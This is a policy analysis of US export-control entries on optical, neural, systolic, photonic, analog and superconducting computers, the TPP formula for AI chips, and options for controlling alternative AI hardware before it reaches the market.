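Governments had controlled some unconventional computers for decades before the 2024 quantum rule. Entry 4A004 on the Commerce Control List covers optical computers, neural computers and "systolic array" computers, however slow they are. Optical and neural computers never sold in large numbers, so the entry applied to few products. Systolic arrays became the core of Google's AI chips, but the official definition probably excludes those chips. Lawyers and historians have written little about 4A004, so most of the evidence comes from successive editions of the control lists.

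### The three designs

The definitions below, slightly shortened, come from the August 2026 text of the regulations on eCFR.

| Paragraph | Design | Official definition |
|---|---|---|
| 4A004.a | Systolic array computers | Computers in which the user can dynamically control the flow and modification of data at the level of logic gates |
| 4A004.b | Neural computers | Devices designed or modified to mimic one or more neurons, whose hardware can change the weights and number of connections among many components based on previous data |
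| 4A004.c | Optical computers | Computers designed or modified to represent data with light, whose logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices |

A logic gate is the smallest working part of a digital circuit and performs a single step such as "AND" or "OR". A weight determines how strongly one artificial neuron influences the next. The entry contains no explanation of "directly coupled", but the phrase presumably means that light from one element drives the next without first becoming an electrical signal.

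The entry has no performance limit, so it covers a laboratory machine that adds two small numbers with light as well as an optical supercomputer. It also covers components specially designed for these machines, and a companion entry covers software for developing or producing them. Exporters need a license to send the machines to China but not to most allies. One exception allows shipments worth up to $5,000 to certain countries, the same limit as in 2001.

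### How far back the entry goes

Wassenaar members drew up their first control lists in 1996. *Computers*, a chapter of their December 1998 list, names optical, neural and systolic computers without a performance limit. The 2001 and 2008 editions of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the American list, do the same.

An earlier version of these controls existed during the last months of COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls. COCOM dissolved on March 31, 1994. That May, BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, published a rule containing the final changes COCOM members had agreed to for electronics, computers and telecommunications. The rule refers several times to "computers controlled by 4A04" but doesn't reprint that entry, because the rule didn't change it.

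The American control is therefore older than May 1994. It almost certainly covered the same three designs, since its entry has the same number and position as the later one. It probably came from COCOM's list, as most of the surrounding entries did. The rule doesn't show when or why governments first agreed to the control.

The 1994 rule shows that officials treated 4A04 computers more strictly than ordinary computers. They measured digital computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops) and controlled those above 260. Even above that limit, they were likely to approve a sale to a suitable civilian buyer in China if the machine did not exceed 1,000 Mtops. They offered no such treatment for 4A04 computers, and they explicitly excluded them from a similar policy for Romania. A slow experimental optical computer could therefore face a stricter review than a digital computer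 at almost four times the control limit.

The next documented change was editorial and did not alter what the entry covered. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) replaced the double quotation marks around the three terms with single ones. It also moved their definitions from the general glossary into 4A004, because no other entry used the terms.

Wassenaar members were willing to remove outdated controls at the time. The same rule dropped mechanical high-speed cameras because technology had advanced, and robots with three-dimensional vision because their connection to military capabilities was too weak, but it left the three kinds of computer on the list. BIS published the rule in October 2018, less than a month before it asked the public to help identify emerging technologies such as AI chipsets. By then, neural computers had been on the control lists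 for at least 20 years.

BIS has since added two paragraphs to 4A004 that set stricter license requirements for optical, neural and systolic computers containing chips that meet the limits in 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. The basic control still covers all such computers with chips below those limits.

### Optical and neural computers stayed in the laboratory

In 1990, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories demonstrated an experimental digital processor that calculated with light. Such experiments were hard to turn into products. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so an optical switch needs special materials and often a lot of power. Light is also hard to store. Meanwhile, electronic chips kept getting faster and cheaper.

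Most optical processors with practical uses were analog signal-processing devices, which the 1994 list covered separately. One paragraph applied to devices that process signals or images directly through the interaction of sound waves and light. These uses included analyzing a signal's frequencies, comparing signals (correlation) and combining them (convolution), all useful in radar. Because the paragraph described what the devices did, officials didn't have to decide whether they counted as computers.

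Another paragraph covered optical integrated circuits for signal processing only if they contained a laser, a light detector and waveguides to carry light between them. Read literally, it would not have covered a circuit whose laser was on a separate chip. Designers can thus use a list of physical features to avoid a control, even if the list accurately describes the devices of its day.

Neural hardware had a similar history. Intel introduced an analog chip in 1989 with 64 artificial neurons and about 10,000 adjustable connections, but it never found a large market. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 and Intel's Loihi of 2017, both modeled loosely on the brain, went mainly to researchers. Neural networks later became very important, but they ran as software on conventional digital chips, which store the weights as numbers in memory and do not change their own connections. The AI boom therefore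 largely did not use the kind of hardware defined in 4A004.b.

Optical and neural computers had probably not reached the market when governments adopted controls on them, and they largely stayed off it. The controls look like false alarms, which are a risk of controlling a technology early, but they seem to have cost companies little because few had sales to lose. Listing these computers may have discouraged some firms from developing or exporting them, but the control lists can't show whether it did, or whether a foreign military wanted one and failed to get it.

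### Systolic arrays and Google's TPU

The third design did reach the market. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson of Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea of systolic arrays in the late 1970s. They named it after the heartbeat, because data moves through the chip in regular pulses. A typical array is a grid of simple cells, and it multiplies a table of numbers as follows:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell.
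2. It feeds the input numbers into one side of the grid.
3. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the result to a running total from the cell above.
4. The cell passes the input sideways and the new total downward.
5. The finished totals come out at the bottom.

A systolic array uses each input number in many calculations after fetching it from memory once. This saves time and energy, because fetching data often takes more of both than doing the arithmetic. The calculations in neural networks are largely matrix multiplications, which suit this design. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use in its data centers since 2015, had a systolic array of 65,536 cells. Amazon later used a systolic array in its Trainium AI chips.

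No public record shows how Google or BIS classified the TPU. Companies normally classify their own products, and BIS generally keeps the rulings it issues on request confidential. For years Google mainly rented access to its TPUs instead of selling them, although sending one to a data center abroad is also an export. The answers below are inferences from the wording of the entries in force before BIS introduced 3A090 in October 2022.

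| Entry | What it covered | Did it cover the first TPU? |
|---|---|---|
| 4A004.a | Systolic array computers | Probably not: users supply data and instructions but can't control individual logic gates |
| 4A004.b | Neural computers | Probably not: software loads the weights, and the hardware doesn't change its connections |
| 3A001.a.9 | "Neural network integrated circuits" | Unclear: the entry set no limits and gave no definition |
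| 4A003.b | Digital computers above a set speed in 64-bit arithmetic | No: its grid worked with 8-bit numbers |

Engineers regard the TPU as a textbook systolic array, but the official definition for 4A004.a better fits a machine made from chips that the user can rewire. The definition requires that the user control data at the level of logic gates. Such machines existed in the entry's early years. Around 1990, the Supercomputing Research Center in Maryland built one called Splash from a row of reprogrammable chips, and its designers described it as a systolic array. Officials may have had machines like Splash in mind, but no known document confirms this.

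The narrow definition left out powerful chips such as the TPU. A definition that matched engineers' usage would have covered the TPU, but also the inexpensive chips with small systolic arrays that companies make for cameras and other devices. Because 4A004 had no performance limit, sending those chips to China would also have required a license unless BIS added a limit or wrote exceptions.

### Neural-network chips and superconducting logic

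The control lists covered neural-network chips separately from complete computers. In the 1994 rule, the entry for the chips reads only "Neural network integrated circuits" and sets no minimum performance score. Most of the neighboring paragraphs had technical limits. The main limit for 32-bit microprocessors, for example, applied only to those that scored at least 80 Mtops.

This wording became harder to apply as neural networks spread. It could mean a chip whose circuits imitate neurons, such as Intel's from 1989, or any chip designed to run neural networks, which by the late 2010s included parts of many smartphone processors. Those processors sold worldwide in very large numbers, so companies and officials probably did not read the entry that broadly. This evidence is indirect, however, because a chip inside a finished phone usually takes the phone's classification.

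BIS deleted the entry, by then numbered 3A001.a.9, in the September 2024 rule. Its stated reason was that 3A090 now controlled chips that could be used for machine learning. The two entries had coexisted for almost two years.

3A090 only partly replaced 3A001.a.9, because it applies only above certain performance levels, whereas 3A001.a.9 applied at any level. A slow chip that imitates neurons may therefore no longer have been controlled as of September 6, 2024, the day BIS extended controls to quantum computers. But 4A004.b still covers neural computers and components specially designed for them. On a literal reading, a chip that learns by changing its own connections could still be controlled as part of such a computer, while a chip that only runs an already trained network probably would not be. BIS didn't explain why it removed 3A001.a.9 but kept 4A004.b.

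Superconducting logic was on the 1994 list too. These circuits carry current without resistance at very low temperatures, and they can switch quickly with very little energy. Unlike the entries for neural and optical computers, this one set a numerical threshold. It covered digital circuits with superconducting gates if the delay of each gate multiplied by the power it used was less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This product is roughly the energy a gate needs for one operation.

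In practice, the energy limit excluded very little. Researchers in Moscow had proposed the best-known form of superconducting logic in the mid-1980s. Its gates use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, not counting the energy for cooling. This is about 10,000 times below the limit, so nearly any useful circuit of this kind would have qualified. Small gates in ordinary silicon chips have since fallen below 10⁻¹⁴ joules as well. The limit therefore no longer separates unusually efficient circuits from common ones, and the control's scope depends almost entirely on the word "superconductive". Today's 3A001.d appears to keep the same limit.

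### The limit for digital computers kept moving

Governments barely changed the wording of the controls on optical, neural and systolic computers, while they repeatedly changed the limit for ordinary digital computers and replaced its unit of measurement between 2001 and 2008.

| Date | Digital computers above this limit |
|---|---|
| February 1994 | 260 Mtops |
| December 1998 (Wassenaar list) | 2,000 Mtops |
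| 2001 | 6,500 Mtops |
| 2008 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| Before October 2018 | 16 weighted teraflops |
| From October 2018 | 29 weighted teraflops |
| August 2026 | 70 weighted teraflops |

The limit rose 25-fold between 1994 and 2001, and about 93-fold between 2008 and 2026. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) also raised the threshold for supercomputers, which were subject to special rules, from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. The United States was already seeking agreement on 2,000.

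These changes took regular work, but delaying them would have increased the licensing burden. In 2018 BIS said that raising the limit from 16 to 29 was only keeping up with technology. It estimated that without another increase the following year, exporters would have to file 600 more license applications annually. By comparison, it later expected 800 extra filings from the entire September 2024 rule. The qubit and error limits in 4A906 may eventually need similar updates if quantum computers become common.

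The change of unit mattered more for AI than any single increase. The older measure, called *composite theoretical performance*, gave partial credit for calculations with short numbers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 1998 formula multiplied each processing element's rate by

*L* = 1/3 + (number of bits)/96

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds, and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. The formula then added up the elements, discounting those after the first.

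The newer measure, *adjusted peak performance*, includes no such credit. BIS defines it as an adjusted peak rate for additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more in floating-point format, which can represent very large and very small values. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit precision, but neural networks usually don't.

Google's first TPU shows how much this choice matters. Each of its 65,536 cells could do a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second. A cautious calculation with the 1998 formula gives it more than a million Mtops, at least 150 times the 2001 limit. Governments would surely have raised that limit by 2015, so the comparison doesn't prove that the old measure would have covered the TPU. But the TPU's grid did no 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it scored zero under the newer measure, and no adjustment to the limit could have brought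 it under the controls.

### Naming a design or measuring performance

Controlling computers by design let officials act before anyone knew how fast an optical or neural computer might become, and spared them from updating a speed threshold every year or two. But they had to guess which designs would matter and describe machines that barely existed. One of the three designs they chose became commercially important, and their definition of it probably did not cover the commercial version.

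The 2024 control on gate-all-around know-how also names a structure, but leading chipmakers had already chosen that structure, so officials could be confident that it mattered and describe it accurately. Officials had no comparable industry choice to guide them when they wrote the entries on systolic, neural and optical computers.

Officials are also more likely to notice when a performance limit is outdated. If the limit for digital computers is too low, license applications pile up and manufacturers complain. Officials had no such warning about 4A004 because few companies sold the machines it described, so few had any reason to ask for a better definition or for the entry's removal. This may explain why its wording has lasted so long, although officials have never said so publicly.

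However, a performance measure works only if it counts the right kind of computation. From at least 2008 until October 2022, the main limit for digital computers did not count the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips do best. 4A004 probably missed the same chips for a different reason. Only the undefined entry for neural-network chips might have covered them, and BIS later wrote 3A090, which suggests that it did not consider the existing entries adequate.

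The 1994 list also used a third method, which was to time a processor on a particular task. It covered processors built for the fast Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a signal into its frequencies and is widely used in radar and sonar. Those that could transform 1,024 data points in less than a thousandth of a second were controlled. The test did not depend on how many bits the processor used or how its circuits were arranged, so it also applied to unusual designs. But it worked because officials already knew which calculation mattered to the military, and it covered only processors built for that calculation.

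## How could alternative AI hardware be controlled before it is sold?

Three kinds of processor could one day compete with the digital chips that run most AI. Photonic processors calculate with light. Analog in-memory processors calculate inside the memory cells that hold a neural network's weights. Superconducting processors use circuits cooled until they lose electrical resistance. At the end of 2025, no company was known to sell any of them in volume for data centers. American controls on AI chips may already cover some of them, but the controls' main formula uses the number of bits in a chip's calculations, which is hard to establish for an analog machine.

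### What the AI chip entry covers

Entry 3A090 covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" that reach a set score, according to the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS calls the score *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

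A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. Each one counts as two operations in the formula because manufacturers count it that way on their data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the scores if a chip has several processing units, and uses the highest score if the chip works at several bit lengths.

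A chip falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its *performance density* is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies that use FinFETs or other non-planar transistors. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some less powerful chips. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centers.

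The formula was the same in the eCFR's August 2026 text, and neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's analysis reports a change to it. The November rule also uses TPP to regulate remote access. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. This is the combined TPP of 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each.

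A note to 3A090 lists types of chip that the entry includes, among them graphics processors, tensor processors, "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". The note doesn't mention photonic, analog or superconducting chips. It's unclear whether "in-memory processors" covers analog ones, because some companies, such as d-Matrix in California, make digital versions.

### One photonic chip, several scores

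Suppose a photonic chip for data centers performs 500 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. If it multiplies 4-bit numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 500 × 4 = 4,000, which is below the 4,800 threshold. At the same speed, it would reach the threshold at 4.8 bits, so an 8-bit version would exceed it with a TPP of 8,000.

Engineers can read a digital chip's bit length off its circuit design. An analog chip represents a number with a physical quantity, such as the brightness of a beam or the resistance of a memory cell. IBM Research describes a memory device that stores each weight as a point on a continuum instead of as 0s and 1s. An analog chip needs converters at its edges to exchange numbers with digital equipment, but their bit length need not match the accuracy of the calculation between them.

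| Reading of the rule | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that the input converters accept | 4 | 4,000 |
| Bits that survive the noise in the calculation | 6 | 6,000 |
| Bits in the number format that the software uses | 8 | 8,000 |
| The optical unit is not a "digital processing unit" | None | None |

All four readings could describe the same chip. Noise is probably the best guide to what the chip can do, but it is a poor basis for a regulation because a brighter laser or better temperature control can change the number of accurate bits after the chip leaves the factory. By the standard conversion, 4 accurate bits require a signal about 400 times as powerful as the noise, and 8 bits require about 100,000 times.

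Manufacturers also describe precision generously. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific*, an analysis of an American company's low-power analog chips, reports the company's claim of up to 32-bit precision but notes that analog circuits have physical inaccuracies. The regulations define a chip's speed as the highest value its maker advertises. A company that advertises high precision to win customers would have a reason to argue for a lower precision when it classifies the chip for export.

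An analog chip can also reach high precision by repeating low-precision steps. In October 2025, researchers at Peking University reported in *Nature Electronics* that they had solved small matrix equations to 24-bit precision with memory cells that hold only 3 bits each. Repetition doesn't raise the TPP, however, so the ambiguity is about what the hardware does in a single step. If the example chip can really handle only 4 bits per step, it must split an 8-bit multiplication into four smaller ones, which cuts its speed to 125 trillion operations per second and its TPP at 8 bits to only 2,000.

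A score of 4,000 doesn't exempt the chip from control. Photonic processors usually need an electronic chip to direct them. If that controller has a 100-square-millimeter die made with FinFETs, the performance density is 4,000 ÷ 100 = 40, far above the 5.92 threshold, and 3A090.a applies. If the company makes the controller with older, flat transistors, there is no area to divide by, and the entry has no rule for that case. The company could therefore change the chip's legal status by choosing an older process for a part that does little of the calculating.

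### BIS once had a rule for analog chips

According to Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, the original version of 3A090, from October 2022, listed analog and multi-level computing units separately from digital ones. It multiplied the operations of the analog and multi-level units by 8, whatever their actual bit length. The example chip would have scored about 8,000, and would have needed a license for China if it also had fast enough connections to other chips.

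BIS removed that paragraph a year later when it rewrote the entry around "digital processing units", partly to simplify the calculations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The loss of the analog rule may have been a side effect. BIS could still argue that a photonic processor with digital inputs and outputs is, as a whole, a digital processing unit. Otherwise, a chip that did 95 percent of its work with light would get a score for only the other 5 percent.

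Restoring the multiplier of 8 would be a simple fix. It would treat a crude 4-bit chip too strictly and a precise 12-bit one too leniently, but exporters would know which multiplier to use. Alternatively, BIS could time chips on a standard neural network and require a minimum accuracy, much as the 1994 list rated processors by their speed on the Fourier transform. This would measure useful performance regardless of how the chip represents numbers. But it would require a working chip, and manufacturers would tune their products to do well or badly on the chosen network.

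Chips that exceed the threshold now face a less strict license policy for sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The example chip would qualify for case-by-case review at 8 bits. The bandwidth limit counts only traffic between the chip and a common type of external memory, so it would barely constrain a design that keeps its weights on the chip.

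### Four ways to write a control

BIS could control alternative hardware based on its performance or architecture, or it could control the parts the hardware needs or the know-how for making it. The table compares these four approaches using five tests drawn from earlier controls.

| Test | Performance threshold | Named architecture | Enabling component | Process know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a measurable parameter? | Yes for digital chips, disputed for analog ones | None needed, but the definition may miss the important machines | Usually, on the part's data sheet | Rarely; officials must name a structure or step |
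| Does it need a scarce input? | No | No | Yes | Yes, unpublished expertise |
| Is there little foreign supply? | Matters for the finished chip | Matters for the finished chip | Matters for the part | Matters for the expertise |
| Will partners join? | Numbers are easy to copy | Governments may interpret the words differently | Essential if the suppliers are abroad | Essential if foreign companies developed the process |
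| Is the harm to research tolerable? | Usually, because slow prototypes are exempt | Less often, because it covers every prototype | Depends on who else buys the part | Depends on how many foreign staff need licenses |

A threshold that ignores architecture does least harm to early research, but it can cover products that officials didn't have in mind. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the AI chip controls covered some general-purpose processors after designers added units for AI calculations. BIS probably hadn't intended this. Such a threshold can also favor one architecture without naming it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records BIS's complaint that the measure it was replacing arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many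 numbers at once.

Defining a control by architecture avoids the problem of bit length, but the definition can miss important machines, as entry 4A004 on optical and neural computers shows. A new definition of "photonic processor" would have to separate chips that calculate with light from the growing number that use it only to communicate. Requiring every step to be optical would exclude most current designs, which return to electronics between steps, while requiring only some optical components could cover ordinary AI chips with optical links.

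A component control works best when every design needs the part. In December 2024, BIS extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data quickly to conventional AI chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The control covers memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of its package, whether or not it follows the industry standard. Three companies supply most of this memory. But an in-memory processor can work without it. The M1076, an analog chip from the American company Mythic, stores up to 80 million weights and multiplies matrices without external memory, according to Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022).

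Know-how controls suit a manufacturing process that a few companies keep secret, such as the one for gate-all-around transistors. They suit photonics less well because several contract factories offer standard photonic processes to outside designers, including universities. A photonics start-up's secret may instead be how it calibrates thousands of optical parts, but it is hard to describe that method in a regulation without also covering telecommunications equipment.

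### How mature is the hardware, and who makes it?

Photonic processors have only just left the laboratory. In April 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its processor could run several well-known neural networks. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale factor. Even counted at 16 bits, that is a TPP of about 1,050, below every threshold in 3A090. Lightmatter's commercial products mainly use light to connect conventional chips.

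Other countries are level with the United States or close behind. Lightelligence, which operates mainly in Shanghai, described its own photonic accelerator in *Nature* the same month. In July 2025, the German company Q.ANT installed a photonic processor at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. That December, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *Science* a chip that uses light to generate images. With only these few installations and demonstrations, photonic processors are still pre-commercial, but an American control on them would not deprive China of the underlying science.

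Analog in-memory chips are further along, though mostly for small devices. Witmem, a Chinese company, has sold them for voice recognition in products such as earbuds since about 2022. In the United States, EnCharge AI announced a chip in 2025 for laptops and workstations that performs more than 200 trillion operations per second, and Mythic raised $125 million that December. A version powerful enough for large AI models would still be pre-commercial.

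| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Assumed bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient Scientific GPX-5 | 0.256 | 32 | About 8 |
| Mythic M1076 | 25 | 8 | 200 |
| Lightmatter's 2025 processor | 65.5 | 16 | About 1,050 |
| EnCharge EN100 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Threshold in 3A090.a | | | 4,800 |

The manufacturing requirements are also modest. WikiChip Fuse, a website about chip technology, lists Mythic's earlier chips as 40-nanometer products with built-in flash memory. China's factories mastered that process generation long ago. *Memory Devices and A/D Interfaces* (Caselli, Debacker and Boni, 2022) presents the memory cells and the converters between analog and digital signals as the central design problems. Both depend more on skilled design than on rare equipment. The presumption that BIS applies to factories making advanced logic chips does not cover such chips.

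Superconducting processors are the least mature. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, raised $23 million in June 2025 and planned to produce a first basic chip by the end of 2026. The Belgian research institute imec is developing superconducting circuits for AI, and groups in Japan and at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have long-running programs. The circuits are digital, so the TPP formula works normally. The control list has covered superconducting logic since at least 1994.

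| Test | Photonic | Analog in-memory | Superconducting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable parameter | Speed yes, precision disputed | Speed yes, precision disputed | Yes |
| Scarce input | Some designs need thin films of lithium niobate, but a leading supplier is Chinese | None obvious | Specialized factories and large helium refrigerators |
| Little foreign supply | No: working chips in China and Germany | No: Chinese companies sell small chips | Probably, though China and Japan have programs |
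| Willing partners | Unknown; Germany would matter | Unknown | More likely, since many already control cryogenic equipment for quantum computers |
| Tolerable harm to research | Yes for a high threshold, no for a control on all prototypes | Yes for a high threshold | Uncertain; the field is small and shares equipment with quantum research |

Superconducting processors pass the most tests, and controlling components suits them best. But the existing controls on refrigerators may not cover the most relevant equipment. They cover dilution refrigerators and pulse tube coolers, which suit quantum laboratories, while a superconducting data center would more likely use a large helium plant like those that cool particle accelerators. European companies dominate the market for these plants, but Chinese institutes have also built them.

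Analog in-memory chips do not depend on scarce inputs, and foreign companies can supply them, so only a performance threshold looks practical for controlling them. The same is largely true of photonic chips, although controls on know-how could help if one company found a much better way to manufacture them. For both, the wording of 3A090 matters more than any new control-list entry would.

### Buying information first

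Officials who don't yet know which design will succeed can ask companies for information before they require licenses. BIS already does this. The quantum general license requires annual reports on foreign staff. Under the January 2025 chip rules, some designers must give information to the factory that makes their chips, and the factory passes it to BIS. The November 2026 rule lets exporters send chips to American-owned companies in five countries without a license if they meet reporting requirements. BIS could require factories to report on photonic and analog AI chips made on older processes too. It can also use the Defense Production Act to make American companies answer industry surveys, without imposing a license requirement.

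A reporting duty can also apply to whoever operates the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a 2023 executive order that required reports on computing clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. The example photonic chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster would need 100,000 of them before it had to be reported, and nobody would have to decide how many bits the chips used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that governments can administer such duties, but notes that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the duty.

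China introduced a registration requirement on October 16, 2026. The same day, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Including those in biomedicine and solar power, the draft would add 40 technologies to China's list, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The 40 technologies include design methods for AI chips built from stacked or side-by-side dies, which photonic processors also use.

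China's draft list was still open to change, but a separate rule requiring advance registration took effect at once, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* describes it as a registration list for the 40 items. Chinese officials can therefore learn who is transferring these technologies, and to whom, before they settle the final controls. A similar American rule for photonic processors could show whether foreign buyers exist. However, a buyer may take registration as a warning that a ban is coming and look for another supplier. China's draft also excludes access to AI models over the internet, so registration would reveal little about that use.

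Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go further and propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. The registry would support security devices built into AI chips that let countries verify how other countries use the chips. They think any technical definition of a relevant chip would be imperfect but workable, provided that governments monitor and renegotiate it. Their proposal depends on much more cooperation than export controls do, but even a government running a national registry would have to decide whether to include photonic chips.

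### When should officials look again?

BIS could publish a threshold and commit to reviewing a technology once it is reached. For example, BIS might promise a review within 90 days if anyone demonstrates a photonic chip with a TPP of 2,400, counted at 8 bits, or if a supplier in any country sells 100 of them. Although the promise would not itself impose a control, investors would know what officials are watching for, and officials would find it harder to ignore the technology until it was on sale everywhere.

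Some existing export limits already change as technology advances. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the 30-billion-transistor limit that certain factories and packagers rely on rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. With this schedule, BIS does not have to write a new rule for each increase, but officials must predict the pace of progress. According to the Federal Register, BIS also raised the limit in two entries from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops because new processors had become easier to combine in groups of up to eight.

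The European Union's AI Act shows the difference between allowing a review and requiring one. It presumes that an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Ansari points out that the Act allows officials to change this number but has no formula for doing so, although the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fixed limit falls behind by a factor of 16 in two years.

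Mandatory steps can also slow a review. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit for digital computers in December 2009. The President did not send Congress a report on the change, under a 1998 defense law, until February 2011, according to the BIS rule in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. A useful trigger would therefore need deadlines for both the start of the review and the decision.

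### The case for acting early

BIS made the best-known argument for imposing controls quickly when it defended its October 2022 chip controls. It wrote in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees but not the wider public, and it later corrected the rule. The argument is weaker for a machine that nobody sells yet, because buyers can't stockpile it, but it still applies to the machine's parts, such as refrigerators, and to know-how that one engineer could take elsewhere.

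Governments can regulate AI hardware today because a few companies make nearly all of it, but Ansari argues that this concentration won't last. On-chip devices to measure or limit a processor's use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If analog chips from 40-nanometer factories became competitive, many more companies could make AI hardware, and the concentration might end before the devices were ready.

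*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, warns that one gap can weaken the whole system of AI chip controls. It says access to older lithography machines has let Chinese chipmakers expand far faster than American policymakers expected. The loophole would be larger if a Chinese company could build good AI hardware with even older machines. But AEI's evidence also suggests that China can make progress with conventional chips, which reduces its need to take risks on new kinds.

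### The case for waiting

Several companies and trade groups that commented on the 2022 controls wanted BIS to consult industry first. One commenter said only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, so some companies would restrict legitimate trade out of caution. Others argued that officials don't fully understand commercial supply chains. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS rejected the claim that the rule was too complex but agreed that early consultation can prevent mistakes.

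These objections are stronger for alternative hardware than they were for Nvidia's chips. In 2022, officials could examine the chips, their customers and their uses. With photonic processors, they would have to guess at all three. The controls would also affect start-ups that depend on foreign investors and researchers. The think tank CNAS made a similar argument about quantum technology in 2023.

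In *Governing the Rule Space*, a study of quantum regulation, Uricchio and Scagliola (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that governments should prepare for new technologies by building the ability to respond instead of trying to predict exact outcomes. For BIS, that would mean having engineers, data and partner agreements ready before it chose a threshold. Without that preparation, waiting is much riskier because officials would start work only after the product appeared.

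How long BIS can wait depends on how fast the hardware improves. Lightmatter's 2025 processor would need to be about 4.6 times as powerful to reach a TPP of 4,800, even with the generous 16-bit count. If its performance doubled every year, that would take about 26 months, roughly as long as BIS took to control the peptide synthesizer. If it doubled every two years, BIS would have more than four years.
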